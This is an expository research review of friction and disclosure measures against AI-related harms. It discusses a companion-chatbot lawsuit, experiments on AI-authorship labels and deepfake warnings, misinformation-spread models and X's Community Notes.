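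Some of the alleged facts count against simple barriers. Sewell paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription himself, so a paywall might not have kept him out. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for other devices. The lawyers said in a footnote that they were not claiming such barriers would be adequate. The app's age rating is better evidence for friction. It rose from 12+ to 17+ in Apple's store around July 2024, and the complaint describes reviews from younger users who said they could no longer get in. A rating is only information, but a phone's parental controls can use it to block the app.

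No court has decided whether the app's design caused the death. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, follows the case through the court record. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. That distinction resembles the one Frischmann and Benesch draw between the manner of speech and its content. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, says she did so after "only a cursory analysis". The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 with no finding of liability. The case illustrates the argument for friction, but it can't show that friction would have saved him.

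Legislators have begun to require both friction and disclosure. From January 2027, a Washington state law will require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. Subramanian notes that the law also requires companies to prevent manipulative techniques aimed at children, such as prompting a child to come back for companionship.

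### An extra click

Most of the case for friction so far rests on analogy and law. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether a small obstacle changes how people use a language model.

In one experiment, 100 people in the United States each received 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. They could press a button to see the model's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. For roughly half the participants, a second button appeared after the first, but only on topics in which they had beaten the model in a five-question warm-up quiz. There they had to confirm that they wanted to see the prediction, and were shown the model's average score on the topic next to their own estimated score. This extra step applied to 49 people in mathematics,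 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and nobody in biology.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues see this as a sign that friction can curb over-reliance on AI. The experiment did not directly show that friction reduces errors, though, and with only 100 participants, it might have missed a small loss of accuracy.

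Unexpectedly, participants also used the model less in biology, where they didn't have to click twice. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had read that the model was worse than they were at mathematics came to doubt it in general. Participants in the friction group did give lower estimates of the model's accuracy in every topic, and tended to be more confident in themselves.

This spillover makes it harder to attribute the effect to the click. The second button added a delay, but it also showed people that they were better than the model. There was no delay in biology, so something else must have caused the drop there, plausibly the information. The experiment had no version with a blank second button, which would have shown the effect of the click alone. The spillover is also a drawback. Nobody had beaten the model in the biology quiz, so people may have turned away from help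 in the subject where they had most reason to accept it.

### Friction that falls unequally

Like the extra click, many kinds of friction apply only under certain conditions, and a condition that looks neutral can affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in systems that help lenders decide on loans or judges decide on sentences. When a prediction is uncertain, the system's designer can withhold it, so that the human decides alone, or show it with a yellow flag.

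Both designs need a measure of uncertainty. If p is the model's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, the usual measure is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when p is 0.5. The designer picks a threshold, and the system intervenes when entropy exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it would intervene when p is between about 0.32 and 0.68.

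The formula doesn't use race or sex, but models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their training data. If the system withholds uncertain predictions, applicants from those groups will more often wait for a manual review and depend on the habits of one loan officer. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay could go through different processes because the lender has less data on one applicant's group.

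Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that withholding is harder to justify than the flag, because it discards information and less restrictive options exist, including the flag itself. They call the flag "selective friction", but a lender can ignore it, so this report classes the flag as disclosure and withholding as friction. By these definitions, their legal argument favours disclosure over friction.

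The flag can itself cause harm, because a lender who sees it may refuse a loan out of caution or prejudice even when the model leans towards granting it. Sargeant and colleagues cite research finding that most lenders' overrides were either no better than random or favoured applicants who were already advantaged. They also describe a Wisconsin ruling that allowed judges to use a reoffending score at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. They doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, since few judges can evaluate such a tool and the score tends to anchor their thinking.

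Sargeant and colleagues use hypothetical cases and say it is uncertain whether flags lead to better decisions in practice. Either design would also leave the model as unreliable as before for the groups it flags most. The researchers mention recalibration as another option. Where the uncertainty comes from a fault in the model, correcting that fault would spare applicants in those groups both the delay and the flag.

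## The case for combining the two

Supporters of combining friction and disclosure concede that a mild notice changes little, and that friction strong enough to stop a harm by itself usually stops a lot of harmless activity too. They propose using several mild measures at once, on the theory that their small effects multiply.

Disclosure can have little effect on how persuasive AI is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it.

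Engineers call the use of several safeguards at once defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe a system that fails only if all its safeguards fail together. If it has ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, the system fails once in ten billion times. If the ten always fail together, the system fails one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add no protection. AI developers are adopting this strategy across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

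Safeguards that look separate can share a weakness. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms, carried by an aircraft that broke up. The fall disengaged one and the break-up disabled two more, leaving only one in place.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails under different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often. They are discussing ways to align AI systems, but the same reasoning favours pairing a notice with a control over using two notices. The people who don't read a notice are mostly not the people who find a way round a control, so each measure may catch cases that the other misses.

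### How small cuts multiply

With misinformation, small cuts also compound over time, because each share can lead to more shares. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose each share of a false post leads on average to 1.2 more. The post then keeps growing until it runs out of new readers. A reminder that cuts sharing by 10% leaves 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the post still grows, only more slowly. If a limit on forwarding cuts the remaining shares by a further 20%, each share leads to 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.864 more. Each round is now smaller than the one before, and the average total is:

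1 + 0.864 + 0.864² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.864) ≈ 7.4 shares

The cascade therefore ends after about seven shares, including the first. With the limit alone, each share would lead to an average of 0.96 further shares, so the cascade would still end, but only after an average of 25 shares.

Together, the two measures cut sharing by 28%. This is enough to stop a post from spreading only if each share would otherwise have led to fewer than 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.39 more shares, so small cuts matter most for posts that are barely spreading.

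### A model of the 2020 election

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, applied this kind of reasoning to real posts. During the 2020 US election, analysts logged 430 false or misleading stories as they appeared, including one that Sharpie pens invalidated ballots. The researchers searched 1.04 billion tweets for posts about these stories and looked for bursts, when the number of posts rose and fell quickly. They found 544 bursts and kept the 454 that their model could reproduce, a total of 10.5 million tweets. They left out the false stories about Dominion's voting software, which people discussed heavily for long periods.

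The model borrows from research on super-spreaders, people who pass a disease to unusually many others. It works in steps of five minutes:

expected posts at step t = exp(α + β·vₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁·δ·e^(−λt) + log(Fₜ₋₁)

Here v is "virality", the attention a story is getting, and F is the total number of followers of everyone who posted in the previous step. α sets the background rate of posting, β sets how strongly attention leads to new posts, and δ and λ control how fast attention fades. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated these values separately for each burst. They then ran the model forward from the first five minutes of each burst, using the follower counts of the accounts that had actually posted at each stage. Over 500 runs, the simulated total came close to the real one.

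The researchers simulated each measure by changing one part of the model. Under a "circuit breaker", a platform stops promoting a trending story but does not delete it.

| Measure | Change in the model | Fall in posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder, weaker | Every account has 10% fewer followers | 26.4% |
| Reminder, stronger | Every account has 20% fewer followers | 40.3% |
| Circuit breaker on every story | Virality is 10% lower after four hours | 45.3% |
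| Removal of every story | Posts stop after four hours | 55.6% |
| Fast removal of every story | Posts stop after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Three strikes, verified accounts only | Accounts disappear after their third false story | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | See below | 53.3% |
| Aggressive combination | See below | 63.0% |

They also simulated the loss of 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021. The article reports a 30% fall in posts with a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

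The modest combination applies the circuit breaker to 5% of content after two hours and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. It also adds the weaker reminder, keeps the missing accounts off the platform, and extends the three-strikes rule to any account with more than 100,000 followers. It does nearly as well as deleting every false story after four hours, which no platform could realistically do. The aggressive combination uses the stronger reminder, doubles the reach and strength of the circuit breaker, halves the response times, and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

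The modest result is roughly what multiplying the measures' separate effects would give. The weaker reminder leaves 73.6% of posts, the three-strikes rule for verified accounts leaves 87.3%, and the missing accounts leave between 77% and 90%, based on the interval. Multiplying these gives 50% to 58%. The full simulation left 46.7%, and the wider three-strikes rule and the circuit breaker could explain the difference. So there is little sign in the model that the measures strengthen one another beyond what multiplication would give.

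Much of the reduction also comes from the reminder, whose strength the researchers assumed based on earlier experiments. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports field trials among people who had spread misinformation before, in which reminders cut the share who spread it by only 2.6% on Facebook and 3.7% to 6.3% on Twitter. In the model, a reminder with a strength of 5% reduces posts by 15.2%, with an interval from 3% to 24.3%.

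The circuit breaker's 10% cut in virality has a much larger effect than showing a post to 10% fewer people, because virality is calculated as a sum of logarithms. For an audience of a million, the cut is equivalent in the equations to losing about three quarters of the followers. This matters little in the modest combination, where the breaker covers so few stories, but it helps explain why a 10% cut on every story has an effect comparable to outright removal.

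Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they could not test the combination in practice because Twitter would have had to apply it to millions of users. They compare their approach to climate modelling, where researchers also have no second world to experiment on. Their model covers one platform, so it cannot show people moving to others. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Urman and Katz that far-right Telegram groups grew explosively around the time that mainstream platforms banned far-right figures. The model also counts posts, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much harm would fall if there were fewer of them.

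### A pause with a lesson

Friction and disclosure can also be combined in a single measure. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, propose interrupting people who are about to like or share a post and teaching them the platform's rules. In one version, users would occasionally have to pass a short quiz before continuing. The quiz would appear at random, so the platform would not need to decide which posts were false. The pause could get people to read a lesson they might otherwise skip, and the lesson could help them choose what to share, which a pause alone might not do.

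The simulation described earlier, in which a pause alone did not raise the average quality of posts, gives this limited support. Jahn and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated users feeds of 15 posts each. When the pause stopped one in ten attempts to reshare, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 reached about 0.41 if users applied the lesson half the time and 0.47 if they always did. More frequent pauses did not raise quality further, and very frequent ones lowered it because they kept users who had learned to pick good posts from sharing them. The highest correlation between a post's quality and its popularity was only 0.139, where 1 would be perfect.

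In the model, the researchers set the probability that a user who has encountered the pause starts choosing posts by quality, so the simulation cannot show that a quiz would teach anyone to do so. Knowing a platform's rules also may not help users much in recognising a false claim. In November 2025 the University of Copenhagen (2025), where some of the researchers work, described a real-world test as the next step.

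A large experiment on Reddit tested a similar idea. Moderators in 33 communities that had volunteered wrote rules for a tool that checks posts as users draft them. One community, for example, requires titles to end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, the tool can explain the problem, block the post until the user fixes it, or both. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 users to have the tool or not, and followed each for 28 days. Users with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of their posts, and their posts received 28.6% more comments.

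An obstacle that people could not learn from would probably have reduced acceptable posts as well. But the experiment did not compare the tool with a block that gave no explanation, or with an explanation alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation. Most of the users were also willing to comply and wanted their posts to stay up. A propagandist could use the same explanation to learn how to get past the filter. A missing question mark is also much easier to detect than a falsehood.

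Where the friction is placed may matter too. In *Friction Against Fiction* (2024), 637 people used a simulated video platform that showed a lesson on emotionally manipulative language. The lesson worked better when viewers could not skip it, but friction throughout the session could make people remember and enjoy the content less. It is still unclear whether such lessons change what people share. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues advertised a similar lesson on Twitter and found no meaningful change in users' posts, but only about 7.5% of the people they targeted were likely to have seen an advert.

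### When measures overlap

The cascade example assumed that the forwarding limit stops a fifth of shares whether or not people have seen the reminder. If instead the limit would have stopped everyone the reminder deters, the two together cut shares by only 20%, and the cascade reaches 25 shares rather than seven.

Experiments with pairs of measures show that their effects sometimes overlap and sometimes complement each other. Fujimoto, Tanaka and Inuzuka, in *Joint Effect of Accuracy Nudge and Warning Label Interventions*, asked 1,399 US adults about sharing COVID-19 headlines. Adding a warning label made an accuracy reminder significantly more effective, but adding the reminder did not make the label significantly more effective. The label may already have deterred most of the people the reminder could reach.

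*A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges* (Chan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong. Neither reminders nor labels had a direct effect, but a "False" label combined with a reminder reduced belief in false news and willingness to share it. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. A video lesson on emotional manipulation helped people tell true headlines from false ones only when it came with an accuracy prompt. The combination worked by increasing belief in true headlines.

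Multiplication cannot explain these last two results, because two measures that do nothing separately should also do nothing together. Perhaps the reminder led people to use information they would otherwise have ignored. If so, the benefit depends on choosing measures that complement each other, and adding more of them won't necessarily help. All three experiments paired one kind of disclosure with another, so they do not test whether the effects of friction and disclosure multiply.

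Such tests need very large samples. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) tried 40 combinations of measures on 4,761 Facebook users. Some combinations had only 89 participants, too few for reliable comparisons. In a second stage with 10,531 people, the researchers gave each person at most one type of measure.

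### When a notice weakens a control

Combining friction and disclosure can work worse than using either alone if people take a notice, or the absence of one, as permission. Jahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a platform tags only some false stories, the untagged ones seem more accurate. Suppose a label reaches 30% of false posts and cuts their sharing by 10%, but people share the other 70% just 5% more because those posts seem to have passed a check. Total sharing of false posts becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.05 = 1.005 times what it was, so a forwarding limit would have to offset slightly more sharing than it would without the label. Users of AI agents might similarly approve a risky action because they assume an automated filter has already checked it.

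A notice can also help people undo a control. Facebook reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly share misinformation, but Jahn and colleagues point out that offenders can reverse this by deleting the flagged posts. If a notice identifies those posts, offenders know which ones to delete. The false posts disappear, but many people may have seen them by then, and the account regains its audience for the next false post.

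Side effects may also build up. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, which found that common measures against misinformation can also make people more sceptical of accurate information. If each notice adds a little doubt, several together could reduce trust in true news more than any one would, and counting false posts would not reveal this loss of trust.

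## Do labels and notes change what people believe and share?

Calculations about combining measures usually assume an effect, such as a label that cuts sharing by 10%. Researchers have measured the effects of real labels in surveys and on one large platform, and the results depend on the label's content. In most surveys, labeling something only as AI-made (an origin label) lowers belief a little and barely changes sharing. Labeling a claim as false or misleading (a veracity label) seems to have a larger effect, but on X (formerly Twitter) these labels have tended to appear after most of the sharing was over.

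### Messages that people know an AI wrote

Gallegos and colleagues ran a survey experiment to test whether origin labels change how persuasive a message is. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write one message for each of four little-discussed policies, on subjects such as geoengineering and importing medicines. Everyone who read about a given policy saw the same text. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

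Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' average effect of nearly 10 points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people rated the message or whether they intended to share it. Most people believed the labels, so they had not overlooked them.

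The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that such arguments are convincing whoever makes them. A label might do more to weaken a message built on personal stories. Older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, but political party, education, knowledge of the topic and experience with AI made no significant difference.

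A British experiment found that an AI label can make people trust a text slightly less without making it less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced people's interest in the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

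Half the participants had first read a short explanation of how people use generative AI to produce news. The explanation weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about generative AI. If a few sentences of background can shrink the effect, the effect may also have shrunk as people became familiar with AI-written text.

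### What the label says

People treat a picture, unlike an argument, as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on pictures that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Across two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post. They said how likely they were to share it or otherwise interact with it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim. The paper reports effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small.

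In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label on an image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23, although the gap between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The "AI-generated" label reduced willingness to share by only 0.04, which was not significant. The "manipulated", "false" and "artificial" labels all reduced it.

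The second experiment separately varied two parts of the label: an AI statement about how the image was made, and a warning that the image "could mislead people". A label with both parts lowered belief by 0.34, the largest reported effect of any label on belief, though neither part made the other more effective. The AI statement alone again had no significant effect on sharing. The other labels also affected sharing less than in the first experiment, and many of the results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. There is therefore stronger evidence that wording changes belief than that it changes sharing.

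Wittenberg and colleagues point out that the plain "AI-generated" label is the closest to the labels several large technology companies use. They add that its weak effect on sharing is a drawback if the aim is to stop misinformation, but may be welcome if the aim is only to tell people how an image was made, since many AI images are harmless entertainment.

People may also fail to see a small label in a busy feed. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) showed 2,472 Canadian residents a mock Facebook feed and found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label, which hid the content until the user removed it, significantly reduced exposure. This label resembles the click-away warning that Kaiser and colleagues tested on search results, so it counts as friction here. No platform used full-screen labels for AI content when Lockhart and Tessono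 wrote.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A warning can fail even when people see it and believe it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appears to admit that someone saw her eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this specific video was a deepfake.

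The table gives the share of viewers who relied on the video, meaning they judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. In the control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

| What people saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control version | 12.0% | 10.4% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
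| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Deepfake, warned viewers who believed it was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised reliance by 76.1 percentage points above the control level without a warning and by 36.7 points with one, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. Each of those groups had fewer than 50 people, so the true figure could be well above or below half. Believing the warning made little further difference. In the second experiment, the believers in the last row also include people who read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

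These figures may overstate the problem. Participants judged an invented person in an invented scandal, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the video as part of the story. Someone watching a crime film will call a character guilty while knowing that he is played by an actor.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who read only the written account did. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard a voice-over that described the witness as a publicity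 seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the voice-over together removed only about half of the video's influence.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept using the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving. This case was fictional too. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so a viewer could reasonably have kept some suspicion.

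Studies of real politicians avoid part of this difficulty, but their findings differ on whether corrections work. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports one such study. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the researchers followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for a week in 2021. Some Americans saw a fake Nancy Pelosi sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Some Dutch participants saw a fake Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

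Most viewers doubted the videos but still thought less of the politicians after watching, especially if they had been supporters. A point-by-point fact-check straight afterwards made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, but if a fake were released just before an election, its effect would need to last only a day or two.

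In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), by contrast, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes eliminated it. The 2,085 participants saw fakes that implied a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Both studies used full corrections instead of short labels, so correction length does not explain the difference. A specific accusation of corruption may be easier to correct than the impression left by watching a politician say something repellent, but neither experiment tested that.

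### Side effects on true and unlabelled content

A label can also make people doubt content that is true. Wittenberg and colleagues describe research by Altay and Gilardi in which an "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true. People assumed that AI had made up the whole story. In a feed that mixes true and false AI-written posts, such a label would discourage sharing of both, much as the obstacle in the simulation by Jahn and colleagues reduced good and bad posts alike.

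In one experiment, labelling posts as AI-generated made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about food and health, half of them true and half false. GPT-4 had written all eight in the style of the social network Weibo, and each appeared at random with or without a red notice that it was AI-generated. On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points. It raised the credibility of false posts by roughly 0.7 points, on the most natural reading of the published coefficients.

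Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made people think of machines as objective, which made false claims that sounded factual more credible, and as cold, which made the explanations in the true posts less credible. They also note that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. A simpler explanation is that the notice may have made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pretest to choose false posts that people found hard to believe and true posts that people found credible, so any added doubt would pull both ratings towards the middle. Lin and Zhang say they know of no earlier study with this pattern, and in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments the AI label made false claims less believable. Lin and Zhang's result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

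Mislabeling genuine content also does harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that a genuine video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8% in the second experiment and from 83.3% to 78.9% in the third. A general warning that deepfakes exist also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, although it did not make people significantly more likely to call the video fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such general warnings.

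Politicians can dismiss an awkward recording as a fake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend. Franziska Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, tested such accusations in a panel experiment with 788 people in its second wave. Calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted three days. People's views on the policy in the video did not change.

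People may also take unlabelled content as authentic. As mentioned earlier, tagging some false stories makes untagged ones seem more accurate, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. A label's meaning seems to depend on what surrounds it. The paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

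Wittenberg and colleagues warn that AI labels might likewise make unlabelled fakes more convincing, but they could not test this because each participant saw only one post. They also cite Altay and Gilardi's work as possible evidence against such an effect. Another feared side effect is that labels make people more worried about online misinformation in general, but the label in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not do this.

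### Labels that say a claim is false

Veracity labels have a better record. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, report that a 2023 review by Martel and Rand found these labels generally effective against false content on social media. Martel and Rand later found that fact-checkers' labels help even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Weikmann and colleagues add that the effects in this literature tend to be modest, and that labels that explain the context work better than short tags.

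An experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands found that notices on misleading posts with AI-generated pictures had no significant effect overall. The researchers used X's image generator, Grok, to illustrate ten false or exaggerated stories about climate change and immigration, such as the Frisian Islands lying under water. Each participant saw one post, either unlabelled or with a notice from an AI system, fact-checkers or other users. All three notices said that AI had created the picture and that the claim was misleading, so the experiment mainly compared the sources of the notices.

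On a seven-point scale, belief in the false claim averaged 3.07 without a notice and between 2.69 and 2.84 with one. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Belief was already fairly low without a notice, so the notices had little room to reduce it.

Among people who saw the immigration posts, the notice from other users significantly lowered belief, from 3.31 to 2.56. It also reduced the picture's credibility more among people with stronger anti-immigration views, the group most inclined to believe it. These results are promising but not settled, because Weikmann and colleagues made many comparisons and the same notice had no measurable effect for climate posts.

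### Community Notes on X

The best evidence from a real platform is about Community Notes, X's system for fact-checking by users. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears under a post only if enough people with differing views rate it helpful.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how popular each post with a note would have been without it. Simply comparing a post's popularity before and after its note would be misleading, because nearly all posts spread more slowly as they age. Between March and June 2023, they tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note. Notes appeared on 6,757 of them. The researchers used the other 33,321, whose proposed notes were never rated highly enough to appear, as the comparison group.

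For each noted post, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes:

estimated count without the note at time t = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + …

Each Y is the number of reposts (or likes, replies or views) of one comparison post at that time, and each w is its weight, which cannot be negative. The researchers used a program to choose weights that made the weighted average match the noted post as closely as possible on all these measures over up to 12 hours before the note appeared. They then corrected for any remaining mismatch. The estimated effect of the note is the gap between the noted post and the weighted average after the note appears.

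Some invented numbers show why there are two ways to express it. Suppose a post and its synthetic control both have 1,000 reposts when the note appears. Two days later the post has 1,270 and the control has 1,500. The post gained 270 reposts instead of 500, so the note cut later growth by 46%. But the final total is only 15% lower, because the first 1,000 reposts had already happened. The real averages show the same difference:

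| Measure | Fall in growth after the note | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives about a quarter, so roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note arrived. In the earlier formula, the effect when applied is 46%, but coverage is only 25% even among posts that get a note. Coverage of all misleading posts must be lower, since many never get a note.

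How much a note achieves depends heavily on how soon it appears. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts into four equal groups by delay:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall over the post's whole life | Reposts averted per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 673 |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 285 |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 95 |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2 |

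The last group's result is indistinguishable from zero. Views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27% more, so notes that late may have drawn attention to old posts. Posts that got a quick note may differ from the rest in other ways, so delay may not explain the whole pattern. X has since sped up the system and now automatically adds existing notes to other posts that use the same image or link.

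The main threat to these estimates is that posts with a successful note are probably more clearly false than posts whose notes failed. People might have lost interest in them anyway, for example because newspapers debunked them the same day. When the researchers limited the comparison to posts whose notes had nearly succeeded, the conclusions held. They also pretended that each note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour, as they should if the method works. Chuai and colleagues studied the same months with a different method and estimated that reposts fell by between 45.6% and 55.2%.

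In X's own randomised test, users who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts than users who could not. Notes may reduce a post's total reposts by more than this, because someone who doesn't repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed. Consistent with this, noted posts travelled through shorter chains of users than other posts that grew by the same amount.

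Part of the fall in engagement could also come from friction. If X's ranking system shows a post to fewer people once it gets fewer likes, a note would reduce the post's reach as well as inform readers. Slaughter and colleagues counted engagement from all causes, so their data cannot separate the two effects.

### Why the two kinds of label differ

An origin label leaves readers to decide what AI authorship implies. An AI-generated picture of an arrest is no evidence that an arrest took place, but an argument for importing medicines is equally sound whether AI or a human wrote it. This may explain why Wittenberg and colleagues found that an origin label reduced belief while Gallegos and colleagues found no effect on persuasion. A label slightly reduced the perceived accuracy of the news article in Wang and colleagues' study, which is an intermediate case because readers rely on the article's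 writer for the facts.

A veracity label tells readers the conclusion directly, and a Community Note usually adds the reason. A note may also make sharing embarrassing, because someone who reposts a claim with a correction underneath may look foolish, a risk that is small when reposting a striking picture marked "AI-generated". On X, notes cut reposts and likes by far more than views, which fits this explanation. Slaughter and colleagues caution that people may only have become less willing to show support in public, without changing their minds. But they also cite research by X in which people who saw a note agreed less often with the misleading post.

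The difference in effect between the two kinds of label is probably smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. The near-zero effects of origin labels on sharing come from surveys, while the 46% fall in reposts comes from a live platform where the notes had already passed a vote. When Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds under the same conditions, the "false" label lowered belief by only 0.09 standard deviations more than the "AI-generated" label.

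### What surveys miss

Survey experiments are designed so that participants see the label, but people scrolling a real feed may miss it. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on screen for at least five seconds, and Weikmann and colleagues showed each post for at least twelve. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had missed the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at.

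Surveys also measure what people intend to do, which Wittenberg and colleagues expect to correlate with real behaviour but not match it exactly. A single session cannot show whether people stop noticing a label after seeing it a hundred times, or whether its effect lasts a month. Researchers know which posts are fake because they choose them, whereas a platform has to work out which are fake and will sometimes label the wrong ones.

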